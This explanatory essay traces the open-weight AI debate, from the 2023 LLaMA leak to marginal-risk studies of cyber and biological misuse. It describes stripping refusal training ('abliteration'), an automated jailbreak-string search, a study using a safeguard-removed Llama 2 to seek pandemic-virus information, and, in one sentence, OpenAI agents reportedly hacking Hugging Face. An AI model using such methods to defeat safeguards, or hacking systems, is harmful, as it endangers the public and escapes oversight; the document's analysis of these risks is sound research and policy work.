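# Open Model Weights and the Divide Between AI Safety Advocates and Accelerationists

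## What are open weights, and who are the safety and accelerationist camps?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, which means the weights stay on the owner's servers and people can use the models only through the owner's website, app or programming interface. Since the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in 2023, companies, researchers and governments have argued over whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models.

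Many commentators treat this argument as a conflict between two groups. Safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want it tested, regulated or slowed. Accelerationists want it built and spread quickly with little regulation. Some critics reply that the two groups are hardly opponents, and others point out that many people arguing about open weights belong to neither.

### What a person gets by downloading a model

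A language model takes in text and calculates, through a very long series of multiplications and additions, how likely each possible next word fragment is. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the predictions are good. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to billions or trillions of numerical dials. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Anyone who has the file of weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has the model.

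Someone who uses Claude, by contrast, sends requests to and gets answers from servers run by Anthropic, the company that makes it, so Anthropic can step in at any point. According to the *Media Monitor* (2026) digest of an MIT Technology Review article, the company runs automated systems that screen requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut down accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported their accounts.

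None of this applies to someone who has downloaded the weights. They can run the model on their own machines without a company monitoring its use, retrain it on their own data, merge it with other models, and keep the same version for as long as they like. They can also remove its refusals. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training only changes the weights, so changing them again can reverse it. One common method is called abliteration, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the site where developers post most open models.

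The same freedom also has legitimate uses. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the guardrails on Claude Opus and Claude Fable blocked Hugging Face's investigators from reverse-engineering the attack, so they used open-weight models instead. People can also keep running weights they have downloaded even if a government order takes closed models offline. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) recounts how a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline.

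A person can download an open model without having the hardware to run it. Some open models are small enough for a personal device, but the largest are not. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people who use the largest open models therefore rent them from hosting companies. A host can refuse a customer, but the customer can then try another host or rent machines and run the model on them.

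A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because copies that people have already downloaded keep working after the developer deletes the original file. The developer cannot repair those copies either. If testers discover a month later that a model helps with some kind of attack, Anthropic can change the version on its servers, whereas Moonshot can only publish a better-guarded version and hope that people switch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", and this loss of control was his main concern.

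Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Firefox maker Mozilla, doubts that losing the power to cut users off matters much (*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, 2026). He argues that a company can cut someone off only through its contract with them, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. This is persuasive for a determined attacker, who can already choose from the two million open models on Hugging Face, but less so for the misuse that Anthropic caught, because those people had Anthropic accounts.

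### Open-weight and open-source

Politicians, journalists and companies often use "open source" for any model that people can download. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, objects to this. He argues that an open-source model should come with the code and tooling that built it and with the training data, or at least an account of the data thorough enough for outsiders to audit. Kimi K3 is only an open-weight model by this definition, because anyone may run and alter it but Moonshot has not released the code and data to that standard. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, is open source because the institute publishes the training data and training code along with the weights. A researcher who wants to know why OLMo gives an odd answer can search the text it was trained on, but with Kimi K3 can only guess from the finished model's behavior.

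There is no settled line between open-weight and open-source AI. Standards groups still argue about how much of the training process a developer must disclose, and CBS News describes Kimi as both. The difference matters a great deal for science but much less for the dispute over danger, since the weights alone are enough to run a model, retrain it or remove its refusals. When Amodei warned Congress about "open-source" AI, he was worried about published weights.

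### The two camps

The best-known safety advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and calls for an immediate end to projects that aim at superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, made a milder request in an open letter in March 2023, asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Many in this camp came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Their central argument is that developers should slow down because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue what people want (the alignment problem), and work on capability is running ahead of work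 on alignment.

Accelerationists think AI poses little danger and that delaying it is the real harm. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose leading figure, Guillaume Verdon, posts under the name Beff Jezos and puts the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at zero or near zero. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the outlook's most famous statement, an October 2023 manifesto. He argues that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of murder. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* summarizes the core belief as the view that the hypothetical benefits far outweigh any risk.

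Accelerationists mostly distrust government, so they look to competition for protection against a dangerous AI, reasoning that if one system turns out badly, a thousand good ones can oppose it. That requires many people to have powerful models, and publishing weights is a direct way to provide them. The safety camp worries that if alignment depends on training that any downloader can reverse, nobody can keep AI aligned for long in a world full of downloadable models.

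### People who fit neither label

Open-source developers have their own reasons for supporting open weights, most of which have nothing to do with superintelligence. Mozilla signed a July 2026 open letter defending open weights alongside Andreessen Horowitz, though Krikorian stresses that Mozilla is a very different company from many of the other signatories. His argument is about who captures the value of AI. By Mozilla's figures, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about four percent of the money. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, supports open models as a defence against a mass concentration of power. Someone can hold either view and still think AI is moving much too fast.

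The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the debate also involves people whose main concern is China. Some Trump administration officials lean against open weights for that reason, while favouring a fast American build-out. Hedlin (2026) shares this concern but argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Views also differ within OpenAI, which signed the July letter a week after Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

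*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats academic critics of the AI industry as a third group, alongside the accelerationists and those who warn of extinction. These critics tend to care about the harms AI does now, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, and they have made the sharpest attack on the idea of two opposed camps.

### The claim that the camps share one ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, place both camps in a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and the movements began in the late 1980s. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share a hope that superhuman AI will let humanity remake itself into something better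 and spread across the universe. Their joint paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, also traces the pursuit of such AI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

Torres argues that the two camps have similar goals. Verdon wants civilisation to use ever more energy, first a planet's, then a star's, then a galaxy's. Longtermists want to maximise value, which for many of them also means enormous populations spread through space. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet square, with the two camps about an inch apart and the field of AI ethics some three feet away. Torres's later essay *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* addresses the objection that one camp wants to stop superintelligence and the other to hasten it. Torres replies that Yudkowsky also wants superintelligence, as soon as possible once someone has solved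 alignment. Yudkowsky and Verdon still disagree about whether the machines must share human values, but Torres calls this a case of the narcissism of small differences.

Torres has a point. The best reply, Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions, for instance that human minds are not unique and that minds descended from ours should settle the stars. But Republicans and Democrats would look just as alike to a medieval peasant, who would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Torres's definition has also changed. In 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig, defined a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more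 than one of the ideologies, while Torres's later essay requires that a person want to create a posthuman species. The stricter test would exclude many safety advocates.

The larger problem is that Torres compares the camps' long-term goals, while their disputes are about what to permit now. A pause that lasts until somebody solves alignment might last decades. During that time, Yudkowsky would have governments forbid exactly what Verdon would have companies do, even though both want the same distant future. Torres does not really deny this, since the same Truthdig essay on accelerationism lists regulation and the open-sourcing of advanced AI among the issues that divide the camps. The disagreement has also drawn political spending. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht describes a campaign by Leading the Future, a pro-industry political fund, against Alex Bores, a New York politician who wants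 AI regulated, and adds that the attacks raised Bores's profile and brought him donations.

So the two camps may well share a picture of the far future and still oppose each other on pauses and regulation. Whether they also disagree about open weights in particular depends on what people in each camp would allow.

### Three positions and three tests

There are roughly three views on publishing model weights. Supporters of the no-limits position oppose any restriction, whatever the model can do. Supporters of conditional release would let developers publish weights until a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a tested level of dangerous ability, after which the release should be blocked or made conditional. Supporters of no frontier release want developers to withhold the weights of the strongest models now, without waiting for a test to show danger.

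Conditional release is the hardest of these positions to define, because what it permits changes as models improve. Anthropic backs open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the blogger Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months. In September, Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, already poses a major cyberattack risk. Depending on the threshold for dangerous capabilities, a supporter of conditional release could end up opposing every new frontier release or accepting all of them. Where someone sets that threshold depends largely on marginal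 risk, the danger that an open release adds to what existing tools already allow.

A person's beliefs about open weights are also separate from how hard that person campaigns about them. Alexander, who belongs to the safety camp, doubts that open weights will last but declines to fight them. He argues that a fight now would use up the movement's political capital and fail, and that the first serious AI-assisted crime will push governments to act anyway. He would rather save the effort for superintelligence, which might give no warning. He reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knows of none that has made open weights the centre of its activism. Their silence is equally weak evidence of approval and of secret opposition.

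If the divide between safety advocates and accelerationists is sharp, a person's camp should predict their position on open weights. It would count against a sharp divide if safety advocates held all three positions, or if many people on either side had no stake in the argument about catastrophe. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) seems to be a counterexample, since it calls for stopping frontier AI development altogether but says this does not require banning open-weight models.

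If the divide is sharp, people's positions should also stay the same as models become more capable. Someone who opposes open weights on principle would have objected to releasing a weak model in 2023, and someone who supports them on principle will not object to releasing a much stronger one later. Supporters of conditional release, by definition, decide based on what a model can do. If most people hold this view, much of the dispute is about where the capability threshold for release should lie and how close models have come to it, and measurement can at least narrow that disagreement.

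Positions should also survive a change in business interest. This is the hardest thing to check, because business interest and stated belief so often align. As Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out, Nvidia gains from a world of many small builders who all need chips, and free Llama models let Meta undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. Anthropic's preferred remedies, which include chip controls and mandatory safety testing, favour companies that already own the computing power. Even danielms discloses a job at a firm that serves open-weight models. None of this shows that anyone is insincere, but a statement that suits the speaker's business is weak evidence of the speaker's convictions. The most useful cases are those in which the business interest changed and the record shows whether the position changed with it.

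## How did the Llama leak of 2023 turn open weights into a dispute?

AI developers had argued about openness for years before Llama. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its research widely. Within weeks, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, in a message OpenAI published in 2024. The company first acted on that view in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version first, then two larger ones, and the full model only in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the caution was overblown. OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and by 2023 it had backed away from open release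 as "just not wise", according to *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023).

Through all of this, OpenAI decided what came out and when. With Meta's model, somebody else decided.

### How the weights got out

Meta announced its language model LLaMA (later written Llama) on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta kept the models fairly small and trained them on up to 1.4 trillion word fragments. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA*, reports that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor. Meta said it wanted to let researchers without large computing budgets study why language models make things up or produce biased and toxic text.

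Meta gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research. Academics, government and civil society researchers, and industry laboratories could apply. Approved applicants received a download link. After that, Meta relied on their word that they would not share the files, because no technical measure stopped them from doing so.

On 3 March someone posted the whole set on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. In an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn (2023), the independent AI researcher Shawn Presser explained how the files then spread. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, but among the pieces that had already arrived he found Meta's original download link, which the leaker had included by accident.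 The link still worked and was far faster, and he shared it publicly. Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser then copied everything, in 90 minutes, to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumes that thousands of people got the model that way.

Presser thinks the leaker was an outside researcher whom Meta had approved, and that Meta could identify the person by matching the link. Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*), it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but stood by its release strategy, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue open research. Meta also tried to have the copies taken down. After its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated 20 March, the code-sharing site GitHub applied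 the request to a network of 403 repositories. Presser responded on 31 March with a *DMCA Counter Notification* (2023), denying that his repository infringed any copyright. The takedowns made the model a little harder to find but could not remove the torrent.

The leak divided opinion at once. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that nobody knows everything these models can do, so each one in wide circulation is another chance for someone to find a dangerous ability. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes his complaint about a "race to the bottom", from maximal control of models to maximal diffusion. It also quotes Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who thought Meta had ended up in the worst position because the model was still fairly closed to the ordinary public but available to any malicious person who wanted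 it.

In The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time without documenting any cases. Even Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, thought the leak would do damage, because companies would trust academics less and share less with them. The Verge called the two sides "openers" and "closers" and said both wanted AI to do less harm and more good but disagreed about how to achieve this. These labels don't correspond to accelerationists and safety advocates.

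### What people built within weeks

The Verge compared LLaMA to an unfurnished apartment block. The model was a raw text predictor that had not been trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request, and most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. Presser guessed that a do-it-yourself ChatGPT was a year or two away.

Both obstacles shrank before the end of the month. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It stores each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which shrinks the 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to about 4 but lowers its quality somewhat. Hobbyists soon had the model running, very slowly, on phones. On 13 March a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of the same small model that followed instructions. The team had used one of OpenAI's models to write 52,000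 examples of instructions and answers, then retrained LLaMA on them, for less than $600 in all. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and here it made a free model behave in some ways like a commercial one.

The leak was only partly responsible for the spread of chatbots based on LLaMA. Stanford's researchers qualified for access under Meta's rules, so Alpaca, their retrained version, would probably have existed anyway. Stanford did not publish Alpaca's weights, but it did publish its data and method, and within days hobbyists with leaked copies of LLaMA repeated the retraining on a single consumer graphics card. Meta had meant to limit LLaMA to approved researchers, but by April anyone with a decent laptop and some patience could run a private chatbot that no company supervised.

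### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, two U.S. senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful risk assessment, and argued that the model's protections were so thin that the company should have known it would spread.

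The senators sent Zuckerberg nine numbered questions and gave him until 15 June to answer. Some were about how many researchers Meta had approved, how it vetted them, and what safeguards it had against public dissemination. Others were about what Meta had done since the release to track the model's use in fraud and spam, including on its own platforms, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through its servers instead of giving them the files. Two were about whether Meta had trained AI on its users' posts. The sixth question mattered most for the later debate. In it, the senators asked whether Meta had any policy for deciding that a model should not be public, for example because of its size or because it was highly capable at particular tasks. Answering this question about capability thresholds would have committed Meta to some form of conditional release.

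The senators wanted answers about open weights but belonged to neither camp. They wrote that open-source AI can help outsiders find and fix flaws and can keep a few corporations from controlling the field. But they objected that, "at least at this stage of technology's development", a central owner can respond to abuse in a way that an open release does not allow. They feared spam, fraud, malware, harassment and obscene material, and did not mention extinction, bioweapons or machines beyond human control.

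They had little evidence about LLaMA itself. They reported that someone had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate chats, and that Stanford had withdrawn its Alpaca demo over wrong and troubling answers, though the news headline they cited also blamed rising costs. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message impersonating a son who needs money, while LLaMA complied. But ChatGPT had gone through refusal training and raw LLaMA had not, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a company trained an open model to refuse, as Meta soon did.

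VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to the open-source AI community. It noted that three weeks earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. Zuckerberg declined to comment, but Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

### Harm and research after the leak

There is no well-documented case of serious harm from the leaked weights. This is limited evidence of safety, because Meta has no record of how people use downloaded copies, and a phishing email does not show which model wrote it. Kapoor and Narayanan's remark about the lack of cases came within days of the leak, so it could only describe earlier models. Still, if LLaMA had caused the large amounts of spam that Ladish predicted, it would have been hard to miss, and by June the senators, who had every reason to look for cases,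 had found only the Tinder example.

The best-known misuse of a Llama model came to light later. Fortune (2024) reports that researchers linked to China's military built ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and aiding operational decisions, on a version of Llama that was then a year old. The model's age suggests that they used one Meta had released deliberately, not the leaked one. Meta told Reuters that this broke its terms, which forbid military use, and GZERO Media quotes Meta's description of the model as "single, and outdated" and so irrelevant to China's progress. Both statements may be true, but neither supports relying on licences as a safeguard, because Meta, which may have learned of the use from the press, could not prevent it.

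The research that LLaMA made possible is much easier to point to, and some of it was safety research. In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, published a method for automatically finding strings of gibberish that make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. The search needs the weights to calculate how changes to the string would affect the model's answer. The researchers ran it on Vicuna, a chatbot built from LLaMA, and found that the same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights they did not have. They had used an open model to find a flaw in closed ones, and attackers could use the same method to exploit it. University researchers could have applied to Meta for access, so this too is better evidence for sharing weights than for leaking them.

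### Llama 2 and the protest at Meta

On 18 July, six weeks after the senators wrote, Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. The previous model had become public against Meta's stated wishes, and its licence forbade businesses to build on it. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, pointed out that a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence. This requirement applied to Meta's largest rivals and almost nobody else. Meta published one version of Llama 2 with safety training and another without it.

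Meta released Llama 2's weights as a matter of company policy and said it would continue the practice, whereas the earlier leak could be blamed on one dishonest applicant. Safety activists now had an opponent who could, in principle, change course. Meta was still releasing open weights in August 2026, when Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that he said benefit foreign labs, as *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports.

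On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office. Their organiser, Holly Elmore, had earlier worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, Elmore (2023) demanded that Meta stop the irreversible spread of model weights, take AI risks seriously, and take responsibility for harms its AIs cause. In the press release, carried in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), she objected to the view of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, that bad actors with powerful AI were no great worry. She did not want a "Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI", and called for regulators to treat AI like medicines or aircraft, which have to be safe before they are sold. DailyAI reported a banner with the words "Don't open source doomsday".

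The protest is one of the clearest early cases of safety advocates campaigning against open weights as such. Elmore announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the sharpest criticism came from within the safety camp. Richard Ngo, whose alignment research the Future of Life Institute had cited in its pause letter, objected to her claim that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". He expected the Llama models released by then to do significantly more good than harm, for the usual reasons that open source does. He thought the protest should be about Meta's policy and what future models might do, and he worried that in five or ten years people trying to prevent catastrophe would have a record of false alarms. Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could do with them, and that later ones would be more so.

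Matthew Barnett planned to attend the protest at Meta although he was "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". He did not think Llama was dangerous yet, but he expected continued releases to eventually let terrorists do great damage, and thought a single biological attack would probably cancel out all the good Meta's openness had done. (By October researchers were testing whether a Llama 2 model stripped of its safeguards could help someone obtain a pandemic virus.) Another commenter asked why anyone was picketing Meta when three other companies were racing harder towards superhuman AI and merely talked about safety more.

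Elmore also dropped one of her original complaints, that Llama was not truly open source. Ngo had pointed out that the complaint was awkward to combine with a demand for Meta to be less open, and she conceded that it was too confusing.

Of the three positions on publishing weights, Elmore's demand is closest to no frontier release, while Ngo and Barnett were near conditional release. They agreed with her about where Meta's policy led, but not about whether the models of 2023 had reached that point.

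### Two open letters

The pause letter had come out in March, weeks after the leak. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) does not mention open source. It comes closest in calling for watermarking systems to help "track model leaks", which assumes that developers mean to keep their weights private. Yet Kahn (2023) lists Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, among the signatories. His company had helped to create Stable Diffusion, the open image generator that the senators later cited for its use in making pornographic fakes, and it released open language models of its own three weeks after the letter appeared.

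Emad Mostaque's signature on the pause letter was consistent with Stability AI's support for open weights, because the company's models, at 3 and 7 billion weights, were far below the GPT-4 level at which the pause would start. That also makes his signature weak evidence of his convictions, since a pause would have held back OpenAI while Stability caught up. Elon Musk also signed, and in March 2024 his company xAI published the weights of its model Grok-1. Connor Leahy, a third signatory, had co-founded EleutherAI and by then opposed publishing powerful models. These three examples show that people who supported a pause could disagree about open weights, though three of more than 31,000 signatories are too few to show how common each position was.

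The other side's letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, came on 31 October 2023, a day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and a day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened. The statement admitted that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same is true of proprietary ones. It argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power. It called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The signatories were defending openness on safety grounds, which an accelerationist who thinks the danger is imaginary would have little reason to do.

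More than 1,800 people signed. Some had an obvious interest, including LeCun, three people from the French start-up Mistral, which releases open models, and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz. But so did Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who criticise the harms the AI industry does today. Other signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. Narayanan and Biderman, who had regretted the leak, also signed.

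The signatories were too broad a group to agree on everything. They acknowledged that they had different views on how developers should manage and release open models, and they set no rule for when a model might be too dangerous to publish. Ngo could have accepted most of what they wrote, but Elmore could not because she wanted the releases to stop.

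## How much danger does releasing weights add?

Elmore and Ngo disagreed about how dangerous the Llama models of 2023 were, and neither had a measurement that could settle it. Researchers have since tried to measure the danger of releasing weights, usually by estimating marginal risk, which is the risk of some harm when a model's weights are public minus the risk with the tools people already have.

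Suppose criminals would carry out 100 attacks of some kind in a year with existing tools, and 103 if a new model's weights were public. The marginal risk of the release is three attacks a year. The criminals might use the new model in 60 of the 103 attacks, but they would have carried out 57 of those without it.

The added danger, or marginal risk, depends heavily on which existing tools the model is compared with. Researchers can compare an open model with a search engine, a closed model that attackers sometimes trick, or the best open model already available. The same release could add a lot of risk compared with a search engine and almost none compared with last month's open model, so two people can give very different estimates of its marginal risk without either being wrong.

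### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk, borrowed from the way security engineers analyse threats. The US government's inquiry into open weights took up the concept the same year. The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A lone hacker and an intelligence service would use the same model very differently.
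2. Work out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Work out what already protects people against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given the previous two steps. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing, and a spam filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using open models themselves.
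6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low. Hackers had long had free tools for this, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models for it. Closed models were not obviously better, because their owners cannot easily tell whether someone looking for flaws is a criminal or part of a security team.

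For sexual images faked without the subject's consent, they found considerable marginal risk. People made such images long before open image generators existed, and a single Telegram bot using older techniques produced more than 100,000. But the generators let people with no skill target a particular person, many run on a phone or laptop, and there were already real victims. The team thought it was too late to keep people from getting the generators, and recommended acting against versions built for this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

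They also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of open-model misuse, each on a different kind of harm, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies did not show on their own that open models increase the danger, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

The paper acknowledges most of its framework's limits. The framework cannot weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. A footnote also sets aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Many safety advocates fear those scenarios most, so somebody like Yudkowsky could accept every result in the paper and still oppose open weights. The paper's coauthors included people from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, all of which had a stake in open models. The low rating for software flaws also assumed that defenders would keep better access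 to the best tools and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence, which was easier to assume in February 2024 than it is now.

### Biology

Biological weapons are the hardest case for supporters of open weights, because a single successful attack could kill millions. People who download an open model can remove its safeguards, so a fair test has to measure what the model does without them.

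In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston to play bioterrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, Meta's standard chat version and one that other people had altered so it no longer refused. They could also search the web to follow up. The researchers chose the 1918 virus because it has a terrible history but would probably fail to spread today, when most people have some immunity to its descendants.

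The participants were supposed to make their bad intentions obvious. Llama 2 reliably refused only blatant requests, so this simulated future models with near-perfect safeguards. The standard version almost always refused, and the altered version nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained everything on the researchers' checklist in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. Invented facts and citations wasted a lot of the participants' time. The researchers could get all the key information out of the altered version in under an hour, but they already knew which answers to ignore.

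Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would give many people the means to acquire pandemic viruses, no matter how good the original safeguards were. They did not claim that Llama 2 was capable enough to do this.

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, criticizes the study for lacking a "just google it" baseline. No group in the study had only the internet, so nobody knows how far 17 similar people would have got with a search engine. The researchers built their checklist from online resources and scientific papers, so the information could already be found. Stanford HAI's summary of the Kapoor team's work also calls the study "a cautionary tale" about leaving out this comparison.

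1a3orn proposed two tests for any claim of this kind. The model has to provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and lacking that information has to be a real obstacle to making a weapon. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium but not physics textbooks. If the hard part of making a biological weapon is likewise getting the materials or doing the laboratory work, a model that explains the theory makes it only slightly easier.

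One of the paper's authors replied, agreeing that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous and that the study did not show current open models significantly raising the risk from non-experts. But the author thought the argument about future models still stood, because a good model is more like a cheap expert tutor than an encyclopaedia. The author also asked whether people confident that AI would not help with biological weapons would bet that it would have roughly no effect on drug research.

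This is a good argument that AI will make biology easier, for bad purposes as well as good ones, but a weaker one that releasing weights adds danger. Much of what a tutor would teach a weapon maker is ordinary laboratory technique, which a closed model will explain to anyone whose request seems innocent. An open model adds danger by answering questions that a closed model would refuse and by allowing activity that a closed model's owner would notice. How much it adds depends on how good the closed model's safeguards are, which the 2023 study did not test.

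### A trial in a real laboratory

Later studies used control groups. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from early 2024 in which using a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with using the internet alone. Both studies covered information gathering and planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the hands-on work.

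Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but 76 people had AI tools blocked, while 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received an objective for each task but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

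The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users grew cells about six days sooner, and 68.8% of them succeeded at that task compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also got further through most tasks even when they did not finish. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

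Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and many beginners would not have been able to tell. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial had too few successes to reliably detect a moderate effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the central tasks, but both groups did far worse. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant result if AI doubled the odds of success. So it is good evidence against a very large benefit for beginners but weak evidence against a modest one.

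The trial did not include open-weight models, but the companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. The results are therefore a fair guide to what an equally capable open model might have done for the same people. They do not show how much an open release adds beyond a closed model with its classifiers on, because nobody in the trial used a model with classifiers on.

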